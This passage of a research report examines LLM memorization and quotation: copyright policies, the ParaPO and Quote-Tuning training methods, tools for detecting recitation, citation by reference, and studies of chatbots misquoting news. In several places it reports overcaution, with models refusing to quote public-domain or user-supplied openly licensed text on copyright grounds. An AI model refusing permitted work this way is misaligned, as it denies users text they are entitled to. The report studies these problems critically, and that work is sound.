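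A similarity rule would have covered both the critic's quotation and the copied paragraph in the short story. The final wording excludes lawful quotations because they don't infringe, but it is harder for engineers to apply. They can measure similarity and memorization, whereas "in an infringing manner" requires them to apply the conditions of copyright law, most of which depend on facts outside the text. A cautious provider may well build the similarity filter anyway. The chapter lets copyright owners complain about a provider but offers no equivalent to users whose lawful quotations the provider blocks.

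| Rule | User's intent | Length | Copyright status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule on creators | An explicit request doesn't unlock protected text | No number | Decisive |
| Anthropic's constitution | The kind of use matters | Brief quotation is mostly fine | Matters |
| Claude's 2025 search instructions | Irrelevant | One quotation, under 15 words | No lyrics at all |
| EU code of practice | Only through copyright exceptions | Only through copyright exceptions | Decisive |

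None of the four makes the user's wish for existing words the deciding factor. They mostly restrict what a user can be given, even on request. The first and last don't protect a student who unknowingly receives a page of Dickens, because the text is in the public domain.

### Refusing quotations that are allowed

A rule that depends on copyright status works only if the model gets the status right. *SHIELD*, a benchmark from 2024, tested this by asking models for protected and public-domain texts, including books, poems and song lyrics, and recording how much they copied and how often they refused. The models tested frequently reproduced protected text and sometimes restricted text that anyone may copy. *SHIELD* also introduced a defence that detects a known work, looks up its status on the web and tells the model whether to refuse. Looking up the status is sensible, since an author's date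 of death is easier to look up than to remember. But the defence would still refuse the critic if it checked only the status of the novel and not the length of the passage.

In *LLMs and Memorization: On Quality and Specificity of Copyright Compliance* (2024), Mueller, Görge and colleagues prompted chatbots as an ordinary user might and counted a match as a potential infringement if it exceeded 160 characters, the threshold in Germany's platform law. They compared protected books with public-domain ones to see whether a model was withholding protected text or was bad at reciting any text. Popular models differed greatly. The researchers also recorded whether models refused or invented text when they didn't produce a protected passage. A test that counts only copied words would score both the same, even though an invented passage can be published under a novelist's name.

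Neither study describes current chatbots, because providers have since replaced the models and changed the safeguards. In a more recent example of over-refusal, from the song publishers' lawsuit, Anthropic's guardrails also affected people who wanted only a line or two. OpenAI says that in September 2025 it replaced its general approach to refusals with "safe completion". A model using this approach could respond to the song request by giving the first line, naming the songwriter and explaining why it was stopping there. The general policy doesn't show whether chatbots do this consistently for quotations.

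### Whether a model can tell that it is reciting

Even a model that understood every request perfectly would need a way to detect whether its output matches an existing text. When a user asks for a new story, the model can avoid reciting a novel only if something in the system detects that the next paragraph comes from one. When a user asks for a quotation, the model may instead invent one. Llama 3.1 70B continued *Sandman Slim* with a plausible monologue that isn't in the book, and a critic who asked for a quotation might get something similar in quotation marks.

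"Knowing" here means only that information about where the words came from can affect what the model writes. Models contain some of that information, since Zhang and colleagues' software could detect an activation pattern associated with recall. But their experiments don't show that a model could report this pattern if a user asked.

Models can also recognize exact wording when shown it. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *DE-COP: Detecting Copyrighted Content in Language Models Training Data* (2024), using excerpts from 165 books. They showed models each original passage alongside paraphrases and asked which was exact. Models did better on books published before their training ended than on later ones. By combining the answers, the researchers identified books suspected of being in the training data with an average accuracy of 72 percent, even for models whose internal probabilities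 they couldn't see.

Picking the original out of a short list is much easier than noticing a recitation in the middle of a story, where there are no paraphrases to compare it with. The verdict also applied to a whole book, while a user needs to know about one paragraph. And 72 percent accuracy would be far too low for screening ordinary answers, because long copied passages are rare. If one answer in 200 contains one, roughly the rate Barmina and colleagues measured for base models given everyday sentences, then 10,000 answers would include 50 copies. A much better checker that caught 90 percent of the copies and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other answers would find 45 copies and raise about 500 false alarms, so only one flag in twelve would be right.

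A false alarm does little harm if the model merely rewrites a paragraph, so this checker might still be useful for fiction. Adding a warning to about one tutorial in twenty would be a nuisance, and rewording legal notices would be harmful.

A provider could also test for recitation by generating the same passage again. A strongly memorized passage will often repeat word for word, which ordinary prose almost never does. This takes several times as much computing, and it misses passages that are memorized less strongly. A passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, repeats only about once in 200 reruns, yet a chatbot with millions of users will produce it regularly. The test would also flag lists of the US states and standard contract clauses, since there is only one sensible way to continue them.

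A model that passed all these tests might still be unable to identify the author of the words it was reciting. That hardly matters for the short story, because recognizing the passage is reason enough to write something else. But the critic needs the author's name and assurance that the wording is exact, for example that "under" hasn't become "beneath".

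## Training a model to copy only when asked

A provider could leave memorized text in the model and train the model to reproduce it only when a user wants it. Post-training is the obvious stage for this, since that is when a model learns to follow requests. Researchers have used much the same preference optimization methods to make models copy less and to make them copy more, but they do not seem to have made the copying depend on what the user asked for.

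### How ParaPO builds its training pairs

Chen and colleagues designed ParaPO (Paraphrase Preference Optimization) to discourage a model from producing memorized text in general, including text that never appears in ParaPO's training examples. To find out what the model had memorized, they gave it the first 64 tokens of each of a million documents from a filtered collection of web pages and had it write the next 32. They ranked the documents by how closely each continuation matched the original, using ROUGE-L, and kept the 16,000 best-recalled segments, each 96 tokens long. They repeated the search for every model they trained because models memorize different things.

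A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then paraphrased each segment, with instructions to keep the meaning and roughly the length. In one segment, a recruitment notice from a Nashville hospital, the paraphrase changes "Located in Nashville, Tennessee" to "Situated in Nashville, Tennessee" and continues in the same way, sentence by sentence.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used way to train on pairs of texts. The paraphrase *y* is the preferred text and the memorized original *x* is the rejected one. The loss for each pair is

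$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

where π with the subscript θ is a text's probability under the model in training, and π with the subscript "ref" is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

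Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +5 for the paraphrase and −15 for the original. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the expression in the large brackets is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Since σ(2) is 0.881, the loss has fallen to about 0.127. The paraphrase is now about 150 times as probable as before, and the original is about three million times less probable. Spread over 96 tokens, the original's drop is an average cut of only 14 percent in each token's probability. The pair now affects the weights about a quarter as strongly as it did initially.

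The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It would also be 0.127 if the log-ratio had fallen to −10 for the paraphrase and −30 for the original, even though the model would then be less likely to produce either text. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still writes well.

The formula has no term for a prompt. The basic version of ParaPO trains the model on two texts alone, so the data doesn't show whether anyone asked for either one.

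### Less copying, and almost no quotation

Chen and colleagues first applied ParaPO to base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared it with two unlearning methods, with ordinary training on the paraphrases alone, and with a version of ParaPO that used random web segments instead of memorized ones.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Web copying | Book copying | Overlap in creative writing | Quotation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
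| Untreated | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning books, gradient ascent | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Unlearning books, NPO | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary training on paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO with random segments | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

All figures are percentages. The web and book columns give the share of passages that the model continued closely from their opening words. Overlap in creative writing is the share of 11-word runs in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile, a large public text collection. Quotation recall is the share of requests for a named poem or the opening of a public-domain book that the model answered with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 on the first 50 words. This standard is lenient, since a quotation with a third of its words wrong could pass.

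Unlearning removed the books it targeted but had little effect elsewhere. ParaPO reduced book copying from 15.6 to 1.6 percent without training on any of the test passages, so what the model learned from web pages evidently carried over to novels. Chen and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to 10,000 web documents kept out of training. The text that was most predictable before ParaPO tended to lose the most probability, while the probability of most other text barely changed.

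The ParaPO paper concludes that the model can internally distinguish memorized text from a paraphrase. If so, a model might be able to notice when it is reciting. But ParaPO may instead have taught the model to be less certain whenever it was very certain. For prose, the two would have nearly the same effect, because a model is seldom sure of the next ten words unless it has memorized them. But a model should be very certain about the next step of a simple calculation, so reducing that certainty could hurt its mathematics. After ParaPO, Llama's score on a mathematics test fell from 58 to 53.5 percent, and its knowledge and reasoning scores fell by about three points each. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, did slightly better at mathematics after ParaPO, so the damage isn't inevitable.

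The loss in quotation ability was much larger. Llama's recall fell from 26.5 to 1.5 percent, and Qwen's from 31 to 12.5 percent. This is unsurprising, because the models learned from the training data to avoid memorized wording everywhere, with no exception for requests for a famous poem.

The method depends heavily on finding the memorized passages first. The random-segment version, which skips this step, reduced book copying only to 12.6 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that when the model has memorized neither text in a pair, there is no consistent difference between the two for it to learn.

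### "Copying: Yes" and "Copying: No"

To preserve the model's ability to quote, Chen and colleagues put a randomly chosen system prompt, either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", in front of each pair. The paraphrase was still the preferred text under "No", but they reversed the pair under "Yes" so that the model learned to prefer the memorized original.

They tested the switch on Tulu 3 8B, a chatbot built from Llama 3.1 8B. The best version used equal parts paraphrase pairs and general preference data, which protects a chatbot's other abilities. In the next table, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers its answers to a reference model's.

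| Tulu 3 8B | Web copying | Overlap in creative writing | Quotation recall | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| Told to be original, no new training | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO with random segments | 18.3 | 7.1 | 24.5 | 79.3 | 33.9 |
| ParaPO | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| ParaPO with 10% general data | 16.7 | 7.1 | 16.5 | 78.2 | 34.1 |
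| Switch, "No" | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| Switch, "Yes" | 14.4 | 8.6 | 21.0 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| Switch with 50% general data, "No" | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |
| Switch with 50% general data, "Yes" | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 34.8 |

Plain ParaPO cut the overlap in creative writing from 8.7 to 5.5 percent, but it also cut quotation recall by four fifths. With the mixed switch set to "Yes", recall was 27.5 percent and overlap was 8.6 percent, both close to the untreated model's. With the switch set to "No", overlap fell to 6.3 percent but recall fell to 10.5 percent, so neither setting kept recall high while reducing overlap in creative writing.

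The high recall under "Yes" also confirms that the passages are still in the weights, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can bring back the text of whole books. ParaPO therefore doesn't help a provider whose legal problem is that the model itself may be a copy.

A low recall score under "No" partly reflects the model following instructions, because the test asks for a poem after a system prompt that forbids copying. But the score doesn't show what the model wrote instead. Training rewarded the model for closely paraphrasing memorized text, and a close paraphrase is a misquotation when the user has asked for the poem itself. If a user of a story-writing app set to "No" asks how *Middlemarch* begins, a refusal would be better for them than a misquotation.

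The "No" setting also lowered the chatbot's general quality. When the training mix included no general data, its AlpacaEval score fell from 32.8 to 5.2 under "No". With general data included, the score still fell by almost nine points. Most requests to a chatbot don't call for a quotation, so a provider that made "No" the default would accept worse answers to nearly all requests.

The random-segment control did surprisingly well on Tulu. It reduced overlap in creative writing to 7.1 percent, as low as the version of ParaPO with 10 percent general data, but kept recall at 24.5 percent, compared with 16.5 percent for that version. Perhaps training on any paraphrase pairs shifts a chatbot's style away from common wording without teaching it to avoid what it has memorized. If so, a provider that cares about quotation might prefer the control to ParaPO, at least for a model like Tulu that already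 copies little from books.

The switch is a fixed label set from outside the conversation. A provider could in principle set it separately for each message, using a small classifier that reads the request and chooses "Yes" whenever the user wants existing text. If the classifier were always right, the system would combine the two mixed settings, with recall at 27.5 percent and overlap at 6.3. If it misclassified one in ten requests of each kind, recall would be 25.8 percent and overlap 6.5, which is hardly worse. This looks like the easiest next experiment, though the system's creative writing would still lose quality under "No".

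A classifier can't handle a request that needs both settings at once. For example, a critic may ask for a draft review that quotes 40 words of the novel and is otherwise new. With the setting at "Yes", the model may quote accurately, but it hasn't been trained to avoid copying a sentence from someone else's review. With the setting at "No", it may misquote the novel.

### What the reduction leaves untouched

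ParaPO mainly shortens long copied runs. In speeches written by Tulu, the most derivative of the three kinds of writing, the share of 11-word runs that occur in the Pile fell from 16.8 to 10.6 percent. The share of five-word runs stayed at 98.4 percent in speeches and rose from 92.4 to 95.4 percent in poems. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model begins a memorized passage as before and departs from it only after several words. A filter such as MemFree has a similar effect, but ParaPO works without a blocklist, and the model can choose a sentence that still makes sense.

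This training does little to stop a model from copying plots and characters. On *CopyBench*, the share of Tulu's stories that copied events fell from 2.0 to 1.2 percent, but the share that copied characters rose from 5.9 to 6.4 percent.

All these experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation, since larger models memorize more. It is hard to guess whether the training would work better or worse on a larger model. A larger model has more text to suppress, but it may also be better at distinguishing a request for a poem from a request for a story. Tulu could recite only 28 percent of the requested texts to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about a chatbot that can recite most of them.

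### Rewarding quotation

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, used a method they call Quote-Tuning to train models to copy more, which they hoped would make answers easier to check. If a sentence in an answer comes word for word from a trusted source such as Wikipedia, software can confirm that the source contains it, and a person needs to check only the rest.

It measures copying with a score called QUIP, for Quoted Information Precision:

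$$\text{QUIP}_C(x) = \frac{\text{number of 25-character runs in } x \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{number of 25-character runs in } x}$$

Here *x* is the answer and *C* is the trusted collection. The chatbot's sentence about the widow's money has 77 characters, so it contains 53 runs of 25 characters. The unbroken match with the novel is 53 characters long and contains 29 of those runs. If the novel were in the trusted collection, the sentence would have a QUIP score of 29/53, or 55 percent.

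The pipeline for question answering starts with 20,000 questions people had typed into Google. Llama 2 7B Chat wrote 32 answers to each, and a program scored every answer by how much text it shared with Wikipedia, using a Bloom filter like MemFree's. The program then looked for two answers to the same question whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths differed by less than 10 percent. If several pairs qualified, it kept the one with the highest average score, and if none did, it dropped the question. DPO then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The length rule is there because preference optimization tends to make a model's answers longer. Without the rule, however, the tuned model's answers to the Google questions were about a tenth shorter.

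| Test | Untreated | Best of 32 answers | Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 34.9 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Questions from Reddit | 26.8 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
| Continuing a Wikipedia passage | 25.7 | 47.9 | 59.2 |

These are average QUIP scores. The model that answered the Reddit questions had trained only on the Google ones, so the effect of training carried over to a different kind of question. Telling the model without this training to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised its score on the Google questions only slightly, from 34.9 to 36.2.

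The middle column comes from generating 32 answers with the untreated model and keeping the highest-scoring one. This achieves most of Quote-Tuning's improvement on the two question tests. The untreated model could therefore already produce much of this wording, and training mainly made it do so on the first attempt. Three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, gained 10 to 15 points on the Google questions.

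The tuned model was also more accurate. When asked who had won the most valuable player award in American basketball most often, the original model named LeBron James, with four, and put Bill Russell second, with five. The tuned model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, in wording that largely matches Wikipedia. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2 to 61.8 percent, although the model also said slightly more often that it had no information. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by less than two points each.

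Quote-Tuning rewards wording shared with Wikipedia but doesn't require the quotation marks or source that a scholarly quotation needs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish one long passage from many short fragments. A model could assemble a false sentence entirely from 25-character pieces of Wikipedia and score well. Someone who asks when a television series began hasn't asked for an encyclopedia's sentences, so the copying that Quote-Tuning increases is mostly unrequested, though Wikipedia's licence allows reuse with credit. A student who pasted such an answer into an essay would have the same problem as the student with the unmarked page of Dickens.

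### The same machinery in reverse

ParaPO and Quote-Tuning both use DPO on a similar number of examples: ParaPO uses 16,000 pairs and Quote-Tuning up to 20,000. A developer could suppress copying by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the Quote-Tuning data. Jeong (2025) did something close to this in a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Punishing Memory, Rewarding Amnesia*, by rewarding outputs that were not memorized and penalizing those that were. Memorization in a fine-tuned model fell by 88 percent on average.

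Success varies with the kind of text. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang and colleagues tested DPO as an unlearning method alongside recall-triggered steering, and recorded the largest reduction in copying that left a model with at least 90 percent of its usefulness. The reduction was 95.7 percent for a Llama model that had memorized chatbot conversations, but only 1.3 percent for memorized mathematics problems.

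ParaPO and Quote-Tuning differ in who writes the training texts. Quote-Tuning chooses between two of the model's own answers to the same question, so the preferred text is always something the model might have written, and the copied words fit the question. ParaPO compares a web page with another model's paraphrase of it, without a question. This difference may help explain why Quote-Tuning did less damage to general ability, but the two projects used different models, so the comparison is rough.

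### Work that comes close

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train a model to copy or not depending on the user's request. Most of the recent work on output still limits the length of matching text. For example, *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) treats matches with a protected collection as risky if they exceed a chosen length, and rewrites them.

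Commercial models often respond to requests for existing text by refusing. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the activations of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with those of a DeepSeek model, using software that separates features found in both models from features found in only one. They found a feature for refusing on copyright grounds that was specific to GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening it stopped the model from reproducing copyrighted material, and weakening it let the model do so. Post-training had evidently given the model a distinct response to such requests, and a provider could presumably have trained it to respond to the same signal in a more useful way.

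Such refusals can block legitimate copying. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models Wikipedia text and asked them to repeat it. Some refused, citing copyright, although the text was openly licensed and the user had just supplied it.

A small Italian experiment makes the comparison this problem needs, though it involves no training. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gave the language model Minerva-7B pairs of prompts about the same work. In one pair, the first prompt asked for the full lyrics of Adriano Celentano's song "Azzurro", to print for karaoke, and the second asked how the song came to be written and became a success. The researchers measured whether the model leaned towards words of compliance or refusal. Across ten such pairs, the difference was significant by itself (*p* =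 0.018) but not after correction for the number of tests they had run. Ten pairs are too few to settle whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of request.

The most useful precedent comes from privacy. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a thesis, trained models to pass on the information that a task needs and withhold the rest. In one kind of example, an assistant has to book an event. The venue needs a name, a date and the number of guests, but the assistant's notes also contain the customer's finances and medical history. GPT-4 wrote the examples and labelled every item as required or restricted, and the models had to work out which was which from the situation. The reward for an answer was

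$$R = \frac{\text{required items included}}{\text{all required items}} - \frac{\text{restricted items included}}{\text{all restricted items}}$$

with a flat −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Because the reward has two sides, a model gains nothing by withholding everything, which would earn zero.

After training on only 590 examples, all six models more often included everything required and nothing restricted. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 24.5 to 73.4 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 38.1 to 62.5 percent. These two larger gains may partly reflect the test's resemblance to the training data, since GPT-4 wrote both. The test also had only 73 examples.

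The same reward could score quotations. Suppose a critic asks for a particular 40-word sentence from a 440-word page, and the chatbot supplies it along with the next 160 words. It included all 40 requested words and 160 of the other 400, so the reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, compared with 1 if it had stopped after the sentence.

Protecting private information is easier than preventing regurgitation in one respect: a customer's medical history is in the prompt, so the model can read it and judge whether to pass it on, whereas a memorized paragraph appears only as the model writes it. ParaPO's results on text outside its training set are the best reason to think that training can influence whether the model reproduces memorized text as it writes.

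### One passage, two requests

To learn that copying depends on the request, a model needs examples in which the request changes and the passage stays the same. Take a memorized passage *x*, a paraphrase *y*, a prompt *q* that asks for the passage and a prompt *n* that asks for something new. With *q*, the original should be the preferred text, and with *n*, the paraphrase should be. Write *m*(*p*) for how far training has moved the model towards the original after a prompt *p*:

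$$m(p) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}$$

The two examples together then have the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(m(q)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-m(n)\big)$$

A model can lower both losses only if it distinguishes the prompts. If it ignores the prompt, *m* is the same in both terms, and the average loss per example can't fall below 0.693, where it started. A model that avoids the passage as thoroughly as in the earlier example, with *m* at −2, would have a loss of 0.127 after the story prompt but 2.127 after the request to quote, for an average of 1.127.

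The "Copying: Yes" and "Copying: No" labels already use this principle, and the model learned to respond to them. The labels never vary, however, whereas people ask for quotations in countless ways. Chen and colleagues leave more varied system prompts to future work. Going further, and putting the signal in the user's own message, would require pairs such as these:

| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
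|---|---|---|
| Quote the sentence about the biscuit tin from this novel | The exact sentence, marked, with the author's name | A reworded sentence in quotation marks |
| Write a story about a widow who hides her savings | A new story | A story that contains the novel's sentence |
| Summarize the chapter with the biscuit tin | A summary in new words | A summary that includes the sentence unmarked |
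| Write a review of the novel that quotes one sentence | New prose with one marked quotation | A review that also lifts a second sentence |
| Give me the first line of this poem | The first line | The whole poem |

The review is the most valuable example because the model has to both quote and avoid copying in the same answer. A single label for the whole answer can't teach this.

Each passage in the training data would have to appear with both kinds of prompt, requests to quote and requests for new text. If the requests to quote all concerned famous speeches and the requests for new text all resembled obscure blogs, the model could learn to recite speeches and paraphrase blogs regardless of the request. ParaPO assigned its labels at random, which prevents this shortcut in a large dataset, but most of its passages are texts like hospital job notices, which hardly anybody would ask for by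 name. A better collection would start from poems, speeches, book openings and software licences.

A model can also learn to copy whenever a prompt contains the word "quote". But a couple who want an epigraph for their wedding programme may never use the word, and a novelist may ask for a scene in which a character quotes her late mother and want every word invented. Prompts like these should make up a good part of the training set, because a model that relies on keywords will get them wrong.

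The unwanted copies also have to be realistic. Chatbots rarely include a long memorized passage in a story, so a developer would have to generate many stories and search them for matches, as Quote-Tuning does with its 32 answers. Inserting a passage by hand would take less work, but the result might look so unlike the model's own writing that the model would learn to avoid clumsy insertions rather than to avoid copying.

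None of this would be expensive. Two prompts for each of 16,000 passages make 32,000 examples. With ParaPO's settings of two passes through the data in batches of 64, training would take 1,000 updates, twice as many as ParaPO needed on four graphics processors. Writing and checking good prompts would probably cost more than the computing.

A model trained this way would also be easier to extract text from, because it would have learned to recite accurately when asked. The provider would still need a separate limit on how much the model may quote from protected works. A developer could teach that limit with pairs in which the preferred answer stops after a few lines and explains why.

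When a training example requests a passage that the model has not memorized, the preferred answer should admit that the model can't reproduce it reliably. Rewarding the exact text here too would train the model to produce wording it can't recall, and it would most likely invent fluent but false quotations. To write these examples, a developer has to test each passage on the model first, as Chen and colleagues did with their million web pages, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

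## Checking a quotation against its source

A provider can also stop relying on the model's memory for quotations. If a chatbot has access to the source text, software can find the passage, copy it unchanged, mark it as a quotation and name the source. A provider with such a system could train its model to recite as little as possible and still supply the critic's 40-word quotation.

### Quotation by reference

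Suppose the critic uploads the chapter with the biscuit tin and asks for the sentence about the letters. Under the method in Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for programmers who build products on Claude, the answer takes four steps:

1. Software splits the chapter into sentences and records where each one is.
2. The model receives the sentences together with the critic's question.
3. In its answer, the model outputs a pointer, in effect "document 1, sentence 212", without writing the sentence out.
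4. Ordinary software follows the pointer and extracts the words from the file, along with their location.

The product can then display the extracted words in quotation marks with a link to the page. The model can't change "under" to "beneath" because it never writes the quoted sentence. Anthropic guarantees that every pointer leads to a real place in a supplied document, but it can't guarantee that the model picked the right place. Any misprint in the file will also appear in the quotation.

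Quotations can also be exact when the model writes the words itself. FullCite, a method from *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document's name or a quotation. During a quotation, it blocks every token that would depart from the document. MemFree does the opposite, blocking the token that would complete a match. Without FullCite's constraint, models in the paper's experiments often produced quotations that differed from the document by a few tokens.

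A stricter design uses none of the model's own prose. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about computational linguistics entirely with passages extracted from research papers, so the source of each passage is recorded from the start. Quote-Tuning had a similar aim and trained a model to repeat wording from Wikipedia, but its answers came with no record of which page the words matched.

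### How often chatbots misquote

A chatbot that can search the web may still misquote what it finds. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, studied this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity available in May and June 2025. They found significant errors in the quoted words or the speaker's name in 12 percent of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. The rate was 4 percent for Copilot and 20 percent for Gemini. An answer can contain several quotations, so the error rate per quotation was probably lower.

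Perplexity invented two quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham and reworded another, quoting a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" as "drastic pay reductions". ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's remark to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named her correctly. Changing a few words could also change the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet" and did not name the speaker.

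Newer models copy much more accurately when given the source and clear instructions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, then asked 222 questions. Each model had to support every clinical claim with a short verbatim quotation. Differences in capitals and symbols did not count as errors, nor did marked omissions. Eleven models quoted accurately at least 94 percent of the time, and the other three, all small, did so between 66 and 79 percent of the time. This test was easier than the broadcasters' because another model had already found the relevant sections, but the results suggest that capable models now rarely garble a text they have just been given. Quotation by reference would help most with small, cheap models and in work where one wrong quotation in fifty is too many.

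Quotations can also go wrong during editing. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI by Steven Rosenbaum, contained invented quotations, including one from the journalist Kara Swisher. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 faulty quotations. He writes that an AI tool "fixed" some of them during editing, and that five rounds of human editing caught the obvious errors but missed some that read well. He has a reputation to defend, but a lawyer gave a similar account in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). A California appeals court fined that lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had written the draft himself and then used ChatGPT to improve it.

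An editing tool could prevent much of this by locking the words between quotation marks, or by listing every quotation that differs from the previous draft. Neither safeguard requires the tool to find the source.

### Exact words that prove too little

A quotation can be exact and still fail to support the sentence it accompanies. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each quotation fully supported its claim, and two of the researchers largely agreed with its verdicts on a sample of 70. The last column in the table also counts claims whose missing evidence the judge found elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

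| Model | Quotations that were verbatim | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 copied text exactly but usually quoted too little. In one answer, it advised starting a patient on low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. Its quotation from the guideline covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose but not the week. A doctor who saw an exact quotation from the right guideline might reasonably assume it supported the whole sentence. When the researchers explicitly told the models to support every point, most models improved, though a gap remained.

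Choosing what to quote is also hard for systems that do only that. Recski and colleagues compared extracted passages with ones that researchers had highlighted by hand. Of the words their best system extracted, 65 percent were highlighted, and it found 45 percent of all the highlighted words. The test used only 20 questions, and some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste. In one case, the annotators kept only a 92-character sentence from a description of about 4,700 characters.

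Preserving a quotation's context is even harder. A pointer can lead to a sentence that the author retracts in the next, or to the words of a character whom the novelist despises. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini presented satire from Radio France as fact. It had also altered a quotation from the programme, but an exact quotation would have misled readers just as much without a note that the speaker was joking. Displaying the surrounding paragraph would help, but would mean copying more of the work.

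Copying by reference makes no difference to copyright. A chatbot that copies a complete song from a database has reproduced the song, just as if the model had recited it from memory.

### Asking the model who wrote it

These methods need a document to copy from, so they don't help when a model recites a paragraph that nobody supplied. Asking the model to name the author works poorly. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models without web access on 7,964 quotations from 2,968 authors. The best model, GPT-5.1, named the right author 26.7 percent of the time. The researchers matched Black and white men and women for fame, which excluded many of the most famous names, so models would do better on Lincoln or Dickens. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models.

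When asked only for the context in which a quotation was written, GPT-5.1 left out the author's name for 47 percent of quotations from white men and 64 percent of those from Black women. When the prompt included the name, GPT-5.1 omitted it in less than 5 percent of cases for every group. Most of these omissions therefore disappear once software has found the source and added the author's name to the prompt.

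Asking a model for a full reference is no safer. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models released in 2026, also without web search, fabricated the reference in 35.3 percent of their responses and got every detail right in only 31.8 percent.

### Tracing a match to its source

Software can instead search the training data for the words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of chatbots from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The tool highlights wording in an answer that also occurs in the training data and shows the matching documents alongside.

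OLMoTrace runs on infini-gram, the sorted index that finds a phrase by repeated halving. For each position in the answer, it looks up where the text from there onward would fall in the sorted list. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so one search per position is enough. It finds the longest spans that don't run past a full stop or line break. To avoid highlighting common phrases, it discards most of these spans and keeps those whose token frequencies have the lowest product, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, merges overlapping spans and ranks the documents by how closely they match the conversation's subject. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens of training data took about four and a half seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

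If OLMo wrote a story that included the widow's money, and the novel were in the training data, the tool would find the nine words from "in a biscuit tin" to "floorboard". They would probably pass the filter, because few other phrases in the story would be as rare. The user could then open the novel and see how much else matched.

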